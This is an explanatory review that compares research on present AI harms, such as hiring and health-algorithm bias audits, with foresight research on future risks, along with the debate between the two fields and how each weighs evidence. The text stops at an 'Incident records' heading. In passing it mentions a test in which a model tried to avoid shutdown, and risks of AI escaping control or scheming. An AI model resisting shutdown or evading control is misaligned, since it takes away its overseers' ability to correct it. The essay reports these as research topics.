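# Research on present AI harms and research on future AI risks: how they differ in timescale, evidence and uncertainty

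## What do the two kinds of research study, and over what timescale?

Research on the harms of artificial intelligence (AI) falls roughly into two kinds. Present-day research studies harms from AI systems already in use, mainly by observing those systems and the people they affect. For example, a team might audit the software a company uses to screen job applicants. Foresight research studies what future AI systems may do or cause, using forecasts, scenarios, arguments and tests for early warning signs. A team doing this work might try to estimate whether future systems could escape human control.

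The two teams would produce very different results. Suppose the auditors take 1,000 applications from men and 1,000 from women with matching qualifications, and the software passes 300 of the men and 180 of the women on to an interviewer. That gap is a result about one product in one period, and a second team with the same access could repeat the count. The control team has nothing comparable to count. It might report an argument that a system with almost any goal would have reason to resist shutdown, a test in which a current model tried to avoid shutdown under artificial conditions, or a probability (say 10%) that people will permanently lose control of some system before 2040. Foresight researchers would accept each of these as a result, but none is an observation of the harm itself, so a reader who accepts only observations will conclude that the team found nothing.

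The terms *forecast* and *scenario* recur in arguments between the two kinds of researcher. A forecast states that a defined event will happen by a date, usually with a probability, such as "a 20% chance that a court orders a vendor to withdraw its hiring software by the end of 2028". A scenario describes a possible future to explore its consequences, without claiming that it is likely. For example, *COVID-19 Surveillance Strengthens Authoritarian Governments* (Clark, 2020) described a 2025 in which cheap surveillance technology had become the greatest threat to democracy. Clark wrote it for Foretell, a crowd-forecasting project that broke such scenarios down into indicators it could monitor.

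A *subjective probability* is a number for how strongly a person expects an event, and it need not come from a counted frequency. When the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, half of them answered 5% or more, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Nobody reached that 5% by counting extinctions. (Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, objected that the wording of the question itself promotes the idea of an existential threat.)

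A *base rate* is how often a kind of event has happened in comparable past cases, such as the share of applicants a firm's recruiters invited to interview in the years before it bought its software. Permanent loss of control over an AI system has no such record, so forecasters have to use a rate from a looser comparison, and people disagree about which comparison is fair. *Construct validity* is whether a measurement captures what it is said to measure. A tool that scores "leadership potential" from recorded speech lacks construct validity if the score mostly tracks accent.

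### Presentists and futurists

Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, divided AI experts into "presentists", who want to focus on existing and near-term AI, and "futurists", who want to focus on the radically transformative AI that may come later. He traced the futurists to the early days of the field, when the mathematician I. J. Good warned in 1965 of machines that would improve themselves until they far exceeded human intelligence. In Baum's account, presentism began after early predictions of human-level machines failed and most researchers turned to systems for particular tasks.

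Two developments revived the quarrel in the 2010s. Deep learning, the technique behind most current AI, began to work well enough that both everyday applications and grand predictions about AI became more plausible. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book on the dangers of machines far more intelligent than people. Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, replied in the *New York Times* in 2016 that such worries were "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today", including discrimination.

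Baum describes different motives for the two groups. Some futurists simply want to build general intelligence. Others reason from ethics: if every life counts equally, future lives count too, and there may be far more of them, so an event that could redirect the whole future deserves attention even if its probability is small. Presentists often distrust speculation on professional grounds, because nobody can test claims about systems that do not exist, and researchers who make such claims fear for their respectability. Baum found it ironic that the principle of equality that leads people to oppose racial bias also leads some futurists to set racial bias aside in favour of long-term issues.

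Baum's labels "presentist" and "futurist" cover more than research on harms and risks. Many presentists are engineers who build narrow products and leave questions of harm to others, and some futurists are trying to build the systems that other futurists fear. Baum proposed instead distinguishing people who pursue AI for its intellectual interest from people who pursue it for the benefit of society. Research on present harms and research on future risks would then both belong to the second group.

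Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) went further in their two-page comment, *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, and called the divide a mistake. They argued that researchers interested in the long term should study the short term, because research directions, policies and collaborations set up now could change long-term outcomes. They also thought researchers on immediate problems could use the long-term group's forecasting and contingency work.

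### Four dimensions in place of two labels

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, objected to the vocabulary. One of the definitions they examined, from the policy researcher Miles Brundage, identifies near-term issues by date (those society is "grappling with today") and long-term issues by technology (those that arise only or mainly once AI is much more advanced). Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh's own wording slides from date to confidence: their near-term challenges are "immediate or imminent", their longer-term ones "less certain". Prunkl and Whittlestone found four separate choices inside the two labels:

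- capabilities: whether to study current AI systems or much more advanced ones
- impacts: whether to study immediate effects on society or possible effects much further into the future
- certainty: whether to study issues that people understand fairly well or more speculative ones
- extremity: whether to study effects of every size or to give priority to the largest

Capabilities, impacts, certainty and extremity are each a spectrum. The first two are about time. Certainty and extremity are more about why a researcher picks a subject, and they conflict because the largest possible effects tend to be among the most speculative. The AI researcher Andrew Ng argued from certainty when he compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, argued from extremity when it said that, other things equal, it cared more about developments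 that would affect more people more deeply.

Prunkl and Whittlestone then plotted capabilities against impacts. The version below has an example issue in each corner, and the two in the top row come from their discussion.

| | Current systems | Much more advanced systems |
|---|---|---|
| Effects far into the future | Biased decisions that harden into irreversible inequality | A threat to humanity's survival |
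| Immediate effects | Hiring software that passes over qualified women | Mass layoffs within months of the release of a system that can do most office work |

The hiring audit belongs at bottom left, where Prunkl and Whittlestone also place the work of the AI Now Institute, a research centre in New York. The control team belongs at top right. The labels "near-term" and "long-term" describe those two corners well enough but don't cover the other two. Prunkl and Whittlestone place most of their own research towards the top left, which they chose because they thought others had neglected it.

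Later work supports their claim of neglect. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) uses Baum's definition of near-term AI as AI that exists or has a clear path to deployment. This definition sets no limit on how long the effects last. The paper also observes that studies of current harms "rarely, if ever" ask how current systems could pose existential threats.

A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *[Link and commentary] Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, accepts that AI capabilities and their impacts can have different timescales but doubts Prunkl and Whittlestone's examples. Its author could see no mechanism by which biased algorithms or changing privacy norms would have "very long-lasting" effects, and suspected that people meant different things by the phrase. Prunkl and Whittlestone might mean decades, perhaps a century or two, while someone concerned with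 humanity's whole future would mean at least centuries and perhaps millions of years. The suspicion is reasonable, since *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022) reserves "long-term" for effects that many future generations would feel, a far stricter test than most discussions of inequality apply. Prunkl and Whittlestone also posed their examples as questions and did not supply a mechanism.

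*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) argues that problems such as surveillance and job automation affect how vulnerable a society is when more advanced systems arrive. On this view, bias in a hiring system could matter in the long term without lasting for centuries, if it helps weaken institutions that people will need later. A stronger version, accumulative risk, holds that many smaller harms could interact until society can no longer recover. Stix and Maas's argument still needs evidence that particular harms weaken particular institutions, which researchers who study present harms are well placed to look for.

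The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* recommends studying a middle timescale, the next 5 to 15 years, as a way around what technology scholars call the Collingridge dilemma. Nobody can predict a technology's effects early on, and once the effects are plain it is often too late to change them. Research on current applications tends to react to mistakes that have already been found, while research on human-level AI rests on assumptions so broad that it gives little guidance for decisions today.

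### A survey aimed at the wrong argument

Prunkl and Whittlestone illustrate the damage the labels do with a dispute from 2016. Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher, argued in *MIT Technology Review* against the idea that superintelligent AI threatens humanity, with Bostrom as his main target. His evidence was a survey that asked AI experts only when superintelligence would arrive. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* records 80 responses, a 41% response rate. Nobody chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never. Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and concluded that few experts saw a threat.

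Dafoe and Russell (2016), in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, replied that Bostrom's case did not depend on advanced AI arriving soon. Bostrom had written that it was "no part of the argument" of his book that a big breakthrough was close, and he thought the experts in his own surveys gave too little weight to late dates. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, was worried about AI but had answered "more than 25 years" to Etzioni's question, so his answer was counted as evidence against worry. Etzioni had not asked about danger, but Bostrom had asked about it in a survey of the 100 most cited AI researchers. More than half of those who responded gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out bad or extremely bad.

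Bostrom's side argued that preparation takes a long time. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) predicts that human-level machines will arrive later than AI scientists tended to expect, but argues that work should begin anyway because making such machines safe would take several decades of research and coordination. A survey of arrival dates cannot refute that argument, although the answer "never", which a quarter of Etzioni's respondents gave, would remove the need to prepare if correct. In Prunkl and Whittlestone's reading, the real disagreement was over how important and tractable it was to work on the problem now, and neither the survey nor most of the quarrel addressed that. Etzioni's published response to Dafoe and Russell apologised for an insult to Bostrom that he had quoted, but maintained that scientists should assess claims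 about AI risk with data.

The word "long-term" has also become misleading because forecasts have shortened. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) pointed out that the most ambitious forecast of 2020 put the median date for transformative AI about three decades away, whereas by 2024 many estimates had dropped to less than ten years. He proposed giving up the terminology. The estimates may be wrong, but they change what the research is about. A foresight team with a forecast for 2030 is looking less far ahead than a researcher of present harms studying how biased hiring affects a generation's earnings.

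### Why "AI ethics" and "AI safety" fit only loosely

Häggström preferred the terms "AI ethics" and "AI safety", and called the difference between them mostly one of emphasis. He says AI safety focuses on what happens once AI can rival humanity for control, while AI ethics focuses on present technology and its effects on issues such as bias, privacy and misinformation. He places his own work mainly in AI safety.

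The history of the two fields partly supports him. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) reports that both became organised fields in the mid-2010s. Safety began with alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend, and drew on Bostrom's writing about existential risk. Ethics developed around statements of principle and new conferences on fairness and accountability. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that researchers who document harms to Black communities in hiring, health and speech recognition mainly publish their work as ethics, so the hiring audit would probably still appear as ethics too.

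Safety research is not limited to future risks. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines safety to include everything from immediate failures to existential dangers, so a study of a medical chatbot that gives patients wrong doses today would be both safety work and present-day research. A good deal of safety research is technical work on existing models. For example, the methods that *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) found only in safety papers include machine unlearning, which removes particular knowledge from a trained model. An engineer can work on that without any view about the future. Catastrophic risk accounts for only a small share of the safety papers in *Whose Safety?*.

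Not everyone who works on present harms dismisses future ones. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) says that the organisation concentrates on current and immediate problems but takes long-term risks seriously, and objects only to treating human-level general AI as the sole focus. Prunkl worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which was known for its long-term concerns, and she and Whittlestone presented their paper at a conference on AI, ethics and society. The two fields also study some of the same problems under different names. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) notes that "transparency" in ethics research and "interpretability" in safety research both concern the difficulty of seeing how a model reaches its outputs. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) uses the two community labels only "for the sake of convenience".

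Public argument has made the labels sound more exact than they are, as names for fields of research began to describe sides in a dispute. After two open statements about extreme AI risk in 2023, Sætra and Danaher (2023) listed many critics from the ethics community, including Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, who were angry about the attention to existential risk.

The evidence a researcher accepts is a better guide to the kind of research than the name of the field. Stix and Maas suggested, in what they called only an indicative sketch, that the two communities may tolerate different amounts of scientific uncertainty and may accept different data and arguments. Their example was a failure in a current AI system. A researcher who studies present harms sees a harm to measure, or a defect to fix before it hurts anyone. A researcher who studies future risks may also see a small-scale demonstration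 of a problem that would return, much larger, in a more advanced system. Both can agree on what the system did and still disagree about whether that inference is sound.

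## How separate are the two communities, and do they compete?

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling on AI labs to pause training of their most advanced models for at least six months, because of "potentially catastrophic effects on society". Critics from AI ethics replied that the letter focused on speculative risks and ignored harms the industry was already causing. In *Views on AI Aren't Binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) argue that this exchange drew wider attention to the dispute between AI ethics and AI safety, and that the usual picture of two opposed camps is false. They see widespread goodwill between the communities and think opinions about AI vary too much to fit into two groups.

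Their account of the quarrel relies heavily on press articles, blogs and social media, where angry opinions are easy to find. Two larger studies have since counted research papers instead, and their results at first seem to show a deep divide.

### Who writes papers with whom

For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 papers published at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept papers whose title or abstract contained at least one of 114 safety keywords (such as "reward hacking") or 102 ethics keywords (such as "algorithmic bias"), then used a language model to discard those whose main subject was neither safety nor ethics, which left 6,442. They classified papers with only safety keywords as pure safety, those with only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and those with both as mixed. They classified authors the same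 way, pooling the scores of each author's papers.

Roytburg and Miller report that 83.1% of co-author links join people in the same field. If researchers chose co-authors without regard to field, the figure would be roughly half, so they do tend to write with people in their own field. But the calculation covers only authors with at least two papers, and in another table Roytburg and Miller class 51.0% of those authors as mixed.

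It is unclear how the paper counted the mixed authors. It also reports that 73.5% of safety researchers' links stay within safety and 68.2% of ethics researchers' links stay within ethics. If 100 links cross between the fields, these percentages imply about 277 links inside safety and 214 inside ethics, so 491 of 591 links, or 83.1%, stay within a field. The numbers fit exactly if there are only two groups. The calculation therefore seems to have left out the mixed authors or assigned each of them to one field.

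The "mixed" group includes authors who work mostly in one field, such as someone with nine papers on fairness and one on robustness. It also includes ethics researchers whose abstracts happen to contain "testing" or "validation", since both words are on the safety list. The 51.0% therefore probably overstates how many people do serious work in both fields, just as the 83.1% overstates how far apart the fields are.

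According to the paper's abstract, 5% of papers are responsible for more than 85% of the connections between the fields. The results table gives this figure for authors instead, with the best-connected 5% lying on 88.1% of the shortest paths from a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the top 5% still lay on 86.4% of these paths. The network therefore depends on a few prolific people whichever field they belong to, and the divide between the fields adds very little to this dependence.

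Their measure of distance is also weaker evidence of separation than it looks. Within five steps of co-authorship, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs can reach each other, compared with 21.5% if the labels were assigned at random. But only 15.0% of pairs within ethics can, so by this measure ethics researchers are slightly less connected to each other than to safety researchers.

The keywords also captured many general engineering papers. *Whose Safety?* re-sorted 4,317 of the same papers under a narrower definition of safety. It kept 81.1% of the ethics labels but only 27.3% of the safety labels, and moved most of the other safety papers to categories for reliability or general machine learning. Some of the distance that Roytburg and Miller measured is therefore between fairness researchers and engineers who make models more robust, and has little to do with views on human extinction.

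### How often researchers discuss the other field

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* compares the content of 3,555 papers but does not examine co-authorship. The sample includes all 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences since 2018. The other 1,780 are safety papers, including preprints from the websites of 35 labs and individual researchers, because AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own.

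A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on two scales. Engagement is how directly the paper deals with the other field's positions. Integration is how far it brings the two fields' concerns or methods together. Counting scores of 3 and 4 as high gives four modes:

| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 96.0% | 94.8% |
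| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 1.36% | 2.71% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 1.19% | 2.14% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 1.48% | 0.34% |

Across both fields, 95.4% of papers are disengaged, meaning that they never mention the other field or mention it only in passing. Three quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never mention it. The scoring cannot detect a deliberate refusal to engage, though that is how Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement. Most of these papers probably had no reason to say more about the other field. For example, a study of whether a credit-scoring model treats men and women alike does not need to discuss superintelligence.

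Few papers in either field are confrontational, with 26 in ethics and 6 in safety. Some of these ethics papers argue that fears about losing control of AI assume a competence that deployed systems often lack. Others argue that attention to future existential threats obscures harms from present systems. Ethics papers are about four times as likely to be confrontational, but the two samples come from different kinds of outlet, which may account for some of the difference. Much of the quarrel took place on social media and web forums, which the study does not cover.

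The scores are less reliable than their precision suggests. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked them by scoring 272 of the papers themselves and measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's reasons wherever their scores differed from its scores, and changed their own where they found the reasons justified. This raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62, but these higher figures are weaker evidence than agreement between two independent judges, because the model's reasons had influenced the second set of scores. Disengaged papers outnumber the rest by 20 to 1, so the broad picture would hold even if many scores were wrong, but comparisons between groups of 32, 59 and 72 papers might not.

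Papers that engage with the other community tend to do so on questions of values. About three in ten of the bridging papers, and the same share of the confrontational ones, deal with moral reasoning in AI systems, compared with one in ten of the disengaged papers. A bridging paper might use a technique from safety research to train a model on moral principles and discuss whose principles to use. A confrontational paper might argue that contested values cannot be combined into a single objective for a model. None of the 91 bridging and confrontational papers deals with robustness against attack, which a fifth of the disengaged papers address.

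### What safety papers are about

*Whose Safety?* used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025, and counted 2,182 as AI safety. Only 28 of those (1.3%) were mainly about the topics that dominate the public debate: keeping control of AI systems, scheming and deception by models, dangerous capabilities and biological risk. Nearly three quarters of the safety papers dealt with interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or training models to behave as intended.

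The count confirms that "safety" is a poor synonym for foresight research. But 1.3% underestimates how much safety research is motivated by concern about catastrophe, because each paper could have only one main subject and the classifier was given only the abstract. A researcher may work on interpretability because she fears that a future model will deceive people, yet never mention this in the abstract. The count also covers only ten conferences, so it leaves out preprints and company reports, where safety researchers often publish first.

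The same data cast doubt on "ethics" as a synonym for present-day research. Only 4.8% of the ethics papers drew on deployed systems and 4.9% reported audits, while 68.5% relied on automated metrics. For safety papers the figures were 0.8%, 0.4% and 93.8%. Ethics researchers study systems in use far more often than safety researchers do, but at these conferences both fields mostly publish measurements of models. The fields differ more in how often their abstracts mention harm to people or social groups (78% for ethics, 11% for safety).

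In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examine a very broad definition of AI safety that includes any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They argue that this definition conflicts with how safety researchers and organisations tend to think and talk about their field.

### How the safety community builds knowledge

Conference papers are also an incomplete record of AI safety because much of the field's thinking happens elsewhere. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska, Ahlawat and colleagues (2024) study the field as an epistemic community, a group held together by shared convictions and shared ways of deciding what is true. They trace its origins to the ideas of existential risk, AI safety itself, and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. They describe four ways the community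 develops these ideas and passes them on: online community-building through career advice and web forums, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

Only research papers normally go through peer review, and many safety papers circulate without it. A newcomer could learn the main arguments on a forum, take career advice from an organisation that accepts those arguments and enter an essay competition on the same subject before submitting anything to a journal. This is a fast way to develop ideas about systems that don't exist yet. Forum readers can be demanding critics, but they may share the premises that most need challenging. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* similarly argues that by building its own intellectual world, the community escaped academia's problems but may also have lost some of its strengths.

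The safety community does have ties to the wider field, however. According to Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy where Ahmed presented the research, the community's members have spread through the technology industry, academia and policy organisations, which gives them a continuing say in the wider debate about AI. Ethics researchers who complain about the safety community's influence are complaining about this reach as much as about any particular argument. Safety researchers have also met directly with researchers on fairness, accountability and transparency, at a two-day meeting in November 2023 described in Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024).

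### The distraction argument

Two communities can work separately without competing, but according to the distraction argument, these two do compete. On this view, money and attention are limited, and talk of catastrophe draws both away from people whom AI is harming now.

Lazar and Nelson (2023), in *AI safety on whose terms?*, made the case in terms of budgets. Companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety research while cutting their "trust and safety" teams, the staff who deal with harms from current systems, and the British government had just put £100 million into a taskforce on advanced models. Lazar, who co-organised the Stanford workshop, and Nelson objected to an agenda they considered too narrowly technical, not to research on future dangers itself. They argued that only a sociotechnical approach, which studies AI together with the people and institutions around it,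 could limit either current or future dangers.

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make a more radical argument in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, published through the research institute DAIR. TESCREAL is their acronym for a group of overlapping beliefs, including transhumanism and effective altruism, that they think motivate the attempt to build human-level general AI. They trace those beliefs to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. They argue that the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and centralise power, while their builders use the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to evade accountability. If they are right, the distraction is useful to the companies, because a firm that presents itself as protecting humanity from future AI can more easily handle questions about its current products.

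Brennan replies in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that the acronym refers to a loosely connected set of beliefs, and questions whether the label is informative. Even if Gebru and Torres are right about where the beliefs came from, that history cannot show whether money for one kind of research would otherwise have gone to the other. Similarly, evidence that companies benefit from stories about uncontrollable AI cannot show whether the stories are true, because, as Bristow and colleagues note, corporations can exploit them for financial gain either way.

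Some people who focus on future risks also treat the two concerns as rivals. *Whose Safety?* quotes Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, who was asked about dangers such as biometric surveillance and replied that once everyone is extinct "all these other issues cease to even matter". That would be true after extinction, but it doesn't settle how to divide effort while extinction is only a possibility.

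### What alarming headlines do to public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested one part of the distraction argument in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom. One group read five headlines about AI as an existential threat, another read headlines about its immediate harms, a third read headlines about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the results.

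Participants then rated existential risks, immediate harms and benefits. In the first experiment, they rated how capable AI was of causing each. In the second, they rated how likely each was within ten years and how large its impact would be. In the third, they gave all of these ratings.

As intended, the existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. In the first experiment, ratings of its capability to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points. Ratings of immediate harms should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from them.

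The second experiment gave the distraction argument its best support. People who read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though this narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for multiple tests (adjusted p = 0.051). The third experiment, the largest, found a rise of 0.11 points, well within the range that chance would produce. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that its margin of error rules out a drop as large as 0.42. However, the third experiment recruited only Americans, while half the people in the second were British, so the third does not rule out an effect in Britain.

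People in the third experiment also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, and that AI was more capable of causing them. Together, the experiments are good evidence that a few frightening headlines do not make the public care less about bias or misinformation. But they measured reactions to a single set of headlines, and years of coverage might have a different effect.

Ratings also don't require the choice at the centre of the distraction argument. A participant can give both bias and extinction nine out of ten, but a foundation with one grant left to award, or a parliamentary committee with one free afternoon, has to choose between them.

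### Money and lawmakers' time

There is much less evidence about competition for money. Lazar and Nelson describe a rise in one kind of spending alongside cuts to another, but companies might have made those cuts anyway to save money. To show that one displaced the other, a study would have to establish what the safety money would otherwise have paid for. A donor motivated by fear of extinction might never have considered paying for a hiring audit, whereas a government with £100 million to spend on AI could have paid for many. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think funding and lobbying may be among the main causes of open confrontation between the fields, but they did not study either.

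Publication counts give indirect evidence of whether the two fields compete for researchers. At the ten conferences covered in *Whose Safety?*, safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5% to 6.4% of all accepted papers. Ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213 over the same period, and their share stayed between 5% and 7%. At the machine-learning and language conferences, however, the ethics share had fallen to 4.2% by 2025, and ethics might have grown faster if safety had not grown at all. Still, if safety had been taking many researchers away from ethics, the ethics share should have dropped more than it did.

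Some people defend extinction warnings by arguing that the warnings attract money that would not otherwise be available. Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* accepts that such warnings can focus attention, but says they become counterproductive if they crowd out other research or erode public trust. It also suggests that visible short-term benefits could sustain investment in work on existential risk. If so, safety researchers have a practical reason to want research on present harms to succeed.

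Government attention to existential risk clearly increased. *Big bang, low bar* (2024) reports that the subject had come up in the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament by the time of the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Tech Policy Press' *The Siren Song of AI Safety*, written the same month, complained that a "well-funded, well-connected group" was increasingly setting the terms of popular debate. Neither piece shows that lawmakers spent less time on present harms as a result. Showing that would require counting hearings, bills and officials' hours before and after the change, and allowing for the possibility that alarm about catastrophe led governments to spend more time on AI overall.

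The argument continued in autumn 2026, when *Whose Safety?* claimed that AI safety had used political and monetary influence to shift attention from harms affecting the public now to existential risks. Its most specific evidence concerns frontier safety frameworks, in which developers set out which dangerous capabilities would oblige them to add safeguards or stop. These frameworks concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Most contain no trigger for discrimination, so they would not oblige a developer to act if its model systematically disadvantaged Black job applicants. NVIDIA and Cohere are exceptions. NVIDIA's framework lists "unlawful discrimination at scale" as a risk and requires an independent ethics committee to review such cases, so a single framework can cover both kinds of harm.

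## What counts as evidence of a harm happening now?

Researchers who study present harms rely mainly on audits of deployed systems, incident records, interviews and fieldwork with affected people, and controlled studies of users. Each method supports a different kind of conclusion. An audit can show that hiring software rejects women more often than men, but researchers would need interviews to learn that some of those women have stopped applying.

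### Audits of deployed systems

An auditor collects the decisions a system has made, or sends it test cases, and compares the results across groups. Many auditors summarise the comparison as a disparate impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If hiring software selects 18% of women and 30% of men, the ratio for women is 0.6. American guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of discrimination, but not as proof.

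*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Unusually, the researchers could see the algorithm's inputs, its predictions and what it was trained to predict, as well as the patients' medical records. Their main sample covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically put patients forward for the extra care if their risk scores were above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

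Black patients were more ill than White patients with the same score, so the scores did not reflect need equally well for both groups. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same scores.

The algorithm did not use race. Its makers had trained it to predict the next year's medical costs, and Black and White patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, because Black patients faced more barriers to care and received less of it. The scores therefore understated Black patients' need for care relative to White patients', and an auditor who checked only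 the cost predictions would have found almost nothing wrong.

To test this explanation, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new algorithms in the same way, changing only what each one predicted. Among people with the top 3% of scores, 14.1% were Black when the algorithm predicted total costs, 21.0% when it predicted avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and 26.7% when it predicted flare-ups of chronic illness. Because nothing else had changed, the choice of target must have caused the difference.

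The study's abstract gives a higher figure, from a simulation. Obermeyer and colleagues replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the Black and White patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%. No real algorithm could follow that rule, because it uses illnesses recorded during the year being predicted. The 26.7% figure is probably a better guide to what a redesigned algorithm could achieve.

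The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Changing the algorithm to predict a mixture of health and cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. The replication is strong support for the original finding because it came from the company being criticised. But neither analysis measured what happened to the patients the algorithm passed over. The conclusion that their health suffered depends on the health systems' assumption that the sickest patients benefit most from extra care.

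### A hiring audit with less access

Most auditors see much less than this. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) audits Barcelona Activa, the city's employment service, whose analysts search for candidates on a commercial platform, TalentClue, review the profiles it returns and send employers a shortlist. Galdón-Clavell had about 497,000 records from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy. Neither she nor Barcelona Activa could see how TalentClue matched and ranked people.

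Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. The gaps appeared when Galdón-Clavell compared shortlisting rates by type of job:

| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
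| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

The service also matched women to vacancies with lower minimum salaries, by €1,147 on average, and the gap persisted within 15 of 20 sectors.

These figures are good evidence that women did worse in full-time and better-paid jobs, but they don't show why. The data contained nothing about qualifications or experience, and Barcelona Activa kept no record of analysts' search terms or their reasons for leaving people out. The platform, the analysts or differences between the candidates could each have produced the gaps, and Galdón-Clavell says the data cannot separate these causes. She could not run a test like that of Obermeyer and colleagues, who could change the target of the algorithm they studied and see what happened.

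Some of her other findings are weaker. People aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of Barcelona's workforce but are effectively absent from the records. Galdón-Clavell calls this structural exclusion, but says someone may have removed older candidates when preparing the data. Missing data seems more likely, because even severe discrimination would probably leave a few older candidates among 497,000 records. She also reports that the service forwarded no non-binary candidates to employers. But there were only 285 records for these candidates, which would produce only one or two referrals at the forwarding rate for Spanish candidates, about 0.5%.

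The counts are also inconsistent. Galdón-Clavell says that 24% of records lack the candidate's gender, yet she gives more than 240,000 records each for men and women, which together would be nearly the whole dataset. Her significance tests treat every record as a separate case, although one person can appear under many vacancies, so the differences look more certain than they are. The paper is a preprint, and her firm, Eticas, sells audits, so it could gain from the continuous monitoring she recommends.

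The gap she found between men's and women's shortlisting rates also narrowed over time, from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. Shortlisting rates roughly halved for everyone over the same period, which alone would have reduced the gap to about 3.3 points. The rest of the fall suggests that women's relative chances improved, so an auditor would have reached a harsher verdict in 2017 than in 2022.

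A correspondence audit can give better evidence of what causes a difference in outcomes. The auditor submits matched fictitious applications that differ only in a sign of the characteristic under study, such as a name that sounds Black or White, and compares the responses. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) explains that the auditor can attribute a difference in responses to that characteristic because everything relevant to the job stays the same. But because the applicants are invented, an audit can't show how many real people lost a chance at a job. Counting them requires records like Barcelona's.

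Published audits can also mislead when taken together. New York City has required annual bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. Galdón-Clavell cites a study of 391 employers in which only 5% had posted an audit, and 96% of the posted audits reported ratios above 0.8. Employers with bad results have the most reason not to post them, so the 96% figure is weak evidence about hiring software across the city.

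### Incident records

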